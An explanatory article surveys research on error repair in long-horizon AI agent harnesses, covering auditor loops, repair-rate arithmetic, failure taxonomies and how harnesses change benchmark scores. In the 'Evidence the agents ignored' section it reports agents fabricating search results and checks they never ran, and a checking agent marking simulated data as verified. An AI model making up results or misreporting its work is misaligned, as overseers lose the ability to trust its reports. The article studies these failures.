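The state is a list of records kept outside the conversation. It covers requirements, files the agent has produced and facts about the environment. Three model roles share the work. A manager plans each subtask and maintains the list, but has no access to the environment. An executor carries out one subtask in a fresh context. An auditor then inspects the result with read-only tools. A requirement can be marked as completed only on evidence from the auditor, so the executor's claim to have finished doesn't change the list.

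When a requirement fails its check, the algorithm keeps it on the list with a note of what went wrong. The next plan can include a retry, a different approach or steps to undo the damage; there is no separate repair instruction. In one task, a dialog box in Wireshark, a network-analysis program, stopped responding. Anthropic's Claude Code harness, running Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus, returned to the same dialog for more than 400 steps and scored 0.59. With the same model, the new loop recorded the failed attempt and the missing evidence, collected that evidence in later rounds and scored 0.92.

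This stopping rule is stricter than ending the run when the model stops calling tools, but it can still fail. In most of the experiments the same model fills all three roles, so the auditor may overlook a mistake for the same reason the executor made it.

### Where the loop came from

Chen and colleagues trace the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing to ReAct, which proposed it as an alternative to acting without written reasoning. Reflexion added repair between attempts. After a failure, the model writes down what went wrong, and the harness includes this note in the next attempt. Other researchers separated planning from execution. In LLM+P, the language model translates the problem into a formal language and a conventional planning program solves it. Plan-and-Act trains one model to plan and another to execute, because language models don't naturally write plans they can carry out.

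Making a complete plan at the start works best when the environment is predictable. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison on well-defined data tasks in which some agents did this and replanned only when necessary. They used a third to half as many tokens as agents that reconsidered after every action, and were just as accurate.

Asking a model to review its own reasoning is a much weaker form of repair. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that such reviews don't reliably improve accuracy without outside feedback and can reduce it. In a comparison of three models, GPT-3.5 was 66% accurate and corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model was 94% accurate and corrected only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that a strong model's few remaining errors are deeper and harder for it to find. If so, better models will make fewer errors but correct a smaller share of them.

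Current harnesses therefore rely more on feedback from outside the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, explains that useful terminal harnesses use command output, files and completion checks to decide whether to retry, repair or stop. Where tests exist, the harness can also return to an earlier version of the code if a change makes it worse.

### How repair changes the arithmetic

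Suppose an agent makes an error on 2% of steps and any unrepaired error ruins the task. Without repair, it completes 100 steps with a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If it catches and fixes 90% of its errors at no further cost, only 0.2% of steps still go wrong, and the probability rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. In general,

Probability of success = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

where *e* is the error rate per step, *r* is the share of errors repaired and *n* is the number of steps.

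| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 34 steps |
| 33% | 26% | 51 steps |
| 50% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 90% | 82% | 346 steps |
| 99% | 98% | 3,465 steps |

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors can complete tasks about ten times as long, because only a tenth as many errors remain. Most of the benefit comes at high repair rates, since repairing half of the errors only doubles the task length.

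The calculation depends on the assumptions of the simple *p*^*t* model, such as a constant error rate and independent steps. It also assumes that every error can be repaired, that repairs happen before later steps build on the error, and that checking never causes harm. The extra steps needed for repairs matter less. A 100-step run contains two errors on average, and if each repair takes ten more steps at the same risk per step, the success rate is still about 79%.

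False alarms can do much more damage because most steps are correct. If the check wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and one in ten of the resulting repairs breaks something, the error rate per step rises by about half a percentage point. Success over 100 steps then drops from 82% to 50%.

An agent can also try to catch errors before acting. In *RoboVerify* (2026), an agent takes over when a robot's control model fails. It proposes several candidate actions, and a verifier picks one. If each candidate is good with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* candidates is good is

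*c* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If the verifier picks a good candidate with probability σ whenever one exists, the round succeeds with probability σ*c*. For example, with *p* = 0.9, three candidates and σ = 0.98, the success rate per round rises from 90% to 97.9%, and the chance of succeeding in all 20 rounds rises from 12% to 65%. Picking at random would not improve the success rate, because σ*c* would then equal *p*.

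Agents in practice fall well short of a 90% repair rate. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered without help from 66 of 201 errors on web tasks, or 33%. The median recovery took three steps, and the longest took 48.

How soon an agent notices an error depends largely on whether the environment reports it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduced faults into agents' tools in 1,920 trials and found that agents relied on explicit error messages to notice them. Models trained to reason at length noticed fewer faults and took more actions than their ordinary counterparts, with no net gain in recovery.

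Agents find it harder to recover from a fault after a long delay. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied faults that produce no error message in long desktop workflows. Special training enabled agents to recover at delays of up to 15 on the paper's scale, but never at 20 or more. Once the screenshots of the original fault were no longer in their working memory, agents tended to fix the symptoms rather than the fault.

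Some errors can't be repaired. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) examined 129 errors that agents made in simulated phone-service, banking and personal-app tasks, and proved from the environments' code that 15 had no possible fix. In nine runs where it could identify exactly when repair became impossible, this always happened when the agent took the mistaken action. No later check would have helped in those runs, so the agent had to avoid making the error.

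### How HORIZON's agents failed

Improving the loop requires knowing which part of it fails. For HORIZON, Wang, Bai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks that they made progressively longer, and collected 3,132 trajectories, of which 1,995 failed. (The total on their project page is 3,357.) A language model judge assigned each failed run one main cause from seven categories.

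| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent continues as if it had worked |
| Instruction | Told to put a block in the "mismatching" bowl, the agent chooses the matching one |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before the data transfer has finished |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every database table has a column for the creation date |
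| History error accumulation | A table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses it |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent proposes a change to payment data, although an instruction still in its context forbids this |
| Memory limitation | The agent loses earlier figures because they no longer fit in its context window |

Success rates on web tasks collapsed after very few extensions, while those on operating-system and database tasks held up until later levels. Success rates on robot tasks fell steeply from the start. Claude's dropped from 96.3% at the shortest level to 25.9%, 11.1% and then 3.7% as the tasks got longer.

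| Domain | Runs | Overall success | Planning errors as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 2,146 | 40.3% | 36.7% |
| Web | 767 | 24.1% | 74.9% |
| Robot arms | 135 | 42.2% | 94.9% |
| Database | 84 | 36.9% | 79.3% |

The share of planning errors is high for the robots partly because their plans were written entirely in advance, so almost any mistake in a plan would count as a planning error.

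Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. That would fit with other evidence on long runs, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it, because it breaks failures down by domain and by model, not by task length. It shows only that planning errors were common. Memory failures also depended heavily on the model, making up 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2.2% of Claude's. The failures are already labeled, so counting each type by task length would test the claim.

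The judge agreed well with a human annotator on 40 failed runs (κ = 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two human experts agreed less well with each other (κ = 0.61). With only one annotator and few runs, the comparison doesn't show that the judge is more accurate than a person. Naming a single main cause is also difficult because the categories overlap. The judge almost never chose history error accumulation, which accounts for 0.1% of operating-system failures and none elsewhere. The judge was instructed to identify the step where the failure first occurs, so a planning error that spoiled fifty later steps would probably count only as a planning error.

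The paper also argues that better models alone won't solve the problem, partly because the two models' success rates converged on long tasks. This is weak evidence, because any two success rates close to zero will be similar. Both models date from 2025, one of them is a small version, and much stronger models have since appeared. One figure also labels the same results GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't match the text. The seven categories are still useful for sorting failures, but the percentages are little guide to how current agents fail.

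### Evidence the agents ignored

Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs to see whether the agent could have known that something was wrong, which a failure category doesn't show. Most of the runs came from two systems in which several agents work together on research questions. For each run, the researchers identified the earliest fault that led to the failure, when its effects became visible, and any evidence against it that appeared in between.

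Faults typically occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 42% of the faults, an agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never performed.

| What the trajectory contained | Runs (of 95) |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error before the visible failure | 68 |
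| An agent acting on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or checker flagging a problem | 29 |
| A response, usually a retry or a new plan | 34 |
| A response that fully removed the wrong state | 0 |

The evidence was therefore present in 72% of the runs, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents typically responded by changing their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the same problem soon returned. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, and the agent would probably have repeated it.

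No response removed the wrong state, largely because of how the study selected faults. It included only failed runs and, within each, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. An agent that repaired its only fault would usually have succeeded, so its run would have been excluded. Even in the failed runs, agents sometimes repaired a serious error and then failed because of a different one. The study therefore shows what failed repairs look like but not how often agents repair their mistakes.

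A separate instance of Claude annotated each run, and no human checked how consistent the labels were. Each instance read its run to the end before labelling it, so some of the evidence may look more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. For 88 of the runs, human labels from an earlier project marked the decisive mistake. Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs, and before the label by any number of steps in 42%. This gives some support to the finding that faults enter early. The systems come from collections published in 2025, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer agents.

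The recommendation that an independent judge read the evidence the working agent ignored also needs a direct test. The annotator thought such a judge could have caught 74% of the faults, but nobody reran the agents with one. *LongHorizon-Harness* provides a partial test, because its auditor does much the same job.

### How much of a score belongs to the harness

Sometimes the harness causes the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The published labels attributed 21 of the 25 failures to a different agent.

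A good harness can also raise a score considerably. Ma and colleagues report these pass rates for the same model with and without their loop:

| Benchmark | Model | Without | With | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (screen and command line) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many output tokens |
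| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | Not given |

The first two comparisons best isolate the loop's effect, because Claude Code executed the tasks both with and without it. In the OSWorld comparisons, the baselines could perform only single actions on the screen, while the new harness could also use the command line. All four comparisons change planning, context and auditing together, so they can't show how much the auditor contributed. Extra computation may explain some of the gain on WeaveBench, but not on Terminal-Bench, where the harness used fewer tokens.

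The loop's effect on token use also depended on the model. On 17 game-related tasks, it raised Qwen's average from 10.7 million to 34.3 million tokens and lowered Opus's from 16.5 million to 11.1 million, probably because Opus needed fewer rounds of repair. Qwen with the loop scored 0.733 on these tasks, while Opus without it scored 0.680.

Switching between existing harnesses can change which model comes out ahead. Ma and colleagues reproduce WeaveBench's official pass rates for two models in four harnesses:

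| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 13.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |

Whether Opus or GPT-5.5 scores higher on WeaveBench depends on the harness. Opus leads by 26 points when both models run in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 leads by 22 points when both run in Codex. Each model did best in its own developer's harness and worst in the other developer's.

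Other comparisons show large gaps between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites differences of 20 points or more between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.6 on a terminal benchmark.

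Comparisons between harnesses often rely on single runs, although scores also change when the same model repeats the same tasks in the same harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this variation by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeating many of the runs unchanged. They found that no harness was consistently best. On 45 difficult programming tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as an unchanged rerun, while changing the model altered 26%.

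The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on a larger set of tasks. One likely cause is that it didn't ask the model to continue when a response reached its length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the difficult tasks. Cost differed between harnesses by less than 10% for some models and by a factor of three or four for another.

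*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Across 642 programming tasks, three models and three harnesses, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for harnesses. But these percentages depend on what the researchers compared. All three harnesses can run a capable model through the same basic loop, and including a harness that often crashed would have raised the harness figure considerably.

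The large and small effects are compatible. A capable programming model can edit files and run tests with very simple tools, so replacing one good harness with another has little effect. Harnesses matter more when a task combines several interfaces, when the model and harness are poorly matched, or when the harness adds a check that the model wouldn't otherwise make. Harnesses can also hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that all the models scored the same when the harness carried out every critical step.

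The harness therefore does not account for a fixed share of a score. To estimate its effect in a particular case, researchers need to run several models in several harnesses and repeat the runs. *MedicalHarness* (2026) has a sensible list of what to hold fixed, including the tasks, model version, context window, time limit and random seeds. Each harness keeps its own prompts, tools and rules for retrying and stopping, because the experiment compares these. Someone choosing an agent only needs to test the model and harness together.

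### Measuring repair

Repairing mistakes is one of a harness's main functions on a long task, but an ordinary pass rate doesn't measure it. An agent may pass because it never made a mistake, because it repaired one, or because the grader missed a mistake that remained. In one part of *SecondChance*, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, including some runs with a duplicate payment.

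Dokme and colleagues measure repair directly by restoring the situation just after a real error and having different models continue from there. In one example, an agent has enabled roaming on the wrong phone line, and the system has returned a success message. Each of 12 models tried to recover from the errors with four levels of help. A complete recovery requires undoing the error and finishing the task without damaging anything else. In conversations with a customer, the agent must also disclose the mistake.

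| Help given | Errors corrected, all models | Complete recoveries, all models | Complete recoveries, GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Told that an error occurred | 2% | 2% | 15% |
| Told where it occurred | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Given a repair plan | 11% | 5% | 27% |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best of the 12 models. Telling most models where the error was barely helped, so detection can't have been their only problem. Some errors had no fix. On phone-service errors with a proven fix, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely in 13 of 18 cases when given a plan, while Llama-3.3-70B corrected the error in 10 but never completed the customer's request. In one environment, agents with a repair plan later undid 13 of their 84 corrections.

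These studies suggest four measures that together describe how well an agent repairs its mistakes:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Errors flagged / all errors | False alarms in runs without errors |
| Delay | Steps from the error to its detection, and from detection to correction | The share of errors never repaired |
| Successful recovery | Complete, lasting recoveries / errors with a known fix | Results for errors with no known fix |
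| Cost | Extra calls or tokens in all attempts / complete recoveries | Normal use on the same task without an error |

The number of calls per repair has to include calls made in failed attempts, or an agent that gives up immediately will look efficient. With a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol used 21 calls for every complete recovery on errors with a known fix, counting all attempts. Llama-3.3-70B used 415 because it rarely succeeded. The median delay over successful repairs is misleading on its own because it leaves out errors the agent never fixed. Reporting the share of all errors repaired within 5, 20 and 50 steps would avoid this.

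Delay and recovery can be hard to measure in ordinary runs because nobody knows exactly when an error began. Researchers can introduce faults at known points, as *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* did, and compare each model's runs with and without them. This controls the timing, but introduced faults may be easier to notice than an agent's own mistakes. *SecondChance* uses real errors, but most models had to continue from another model's history and may have found its reasoning harder to question or follow than their own.

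The choice of errors also affects how widely a repair rate can be applied. If GPT-6.1-sol repaired 16% of all its errors, success in the 100-step example would rise from 13% to only 18%. But *SecondChance* includes only errors that changed something in the environment and still needed repair, so it leaves out the failed commands and rejected edits that agents often correct on the next turn. A repair rate used to calculate success on long tasks should be measured on all the errors in a sample of complete runs, including runs that succeeded.
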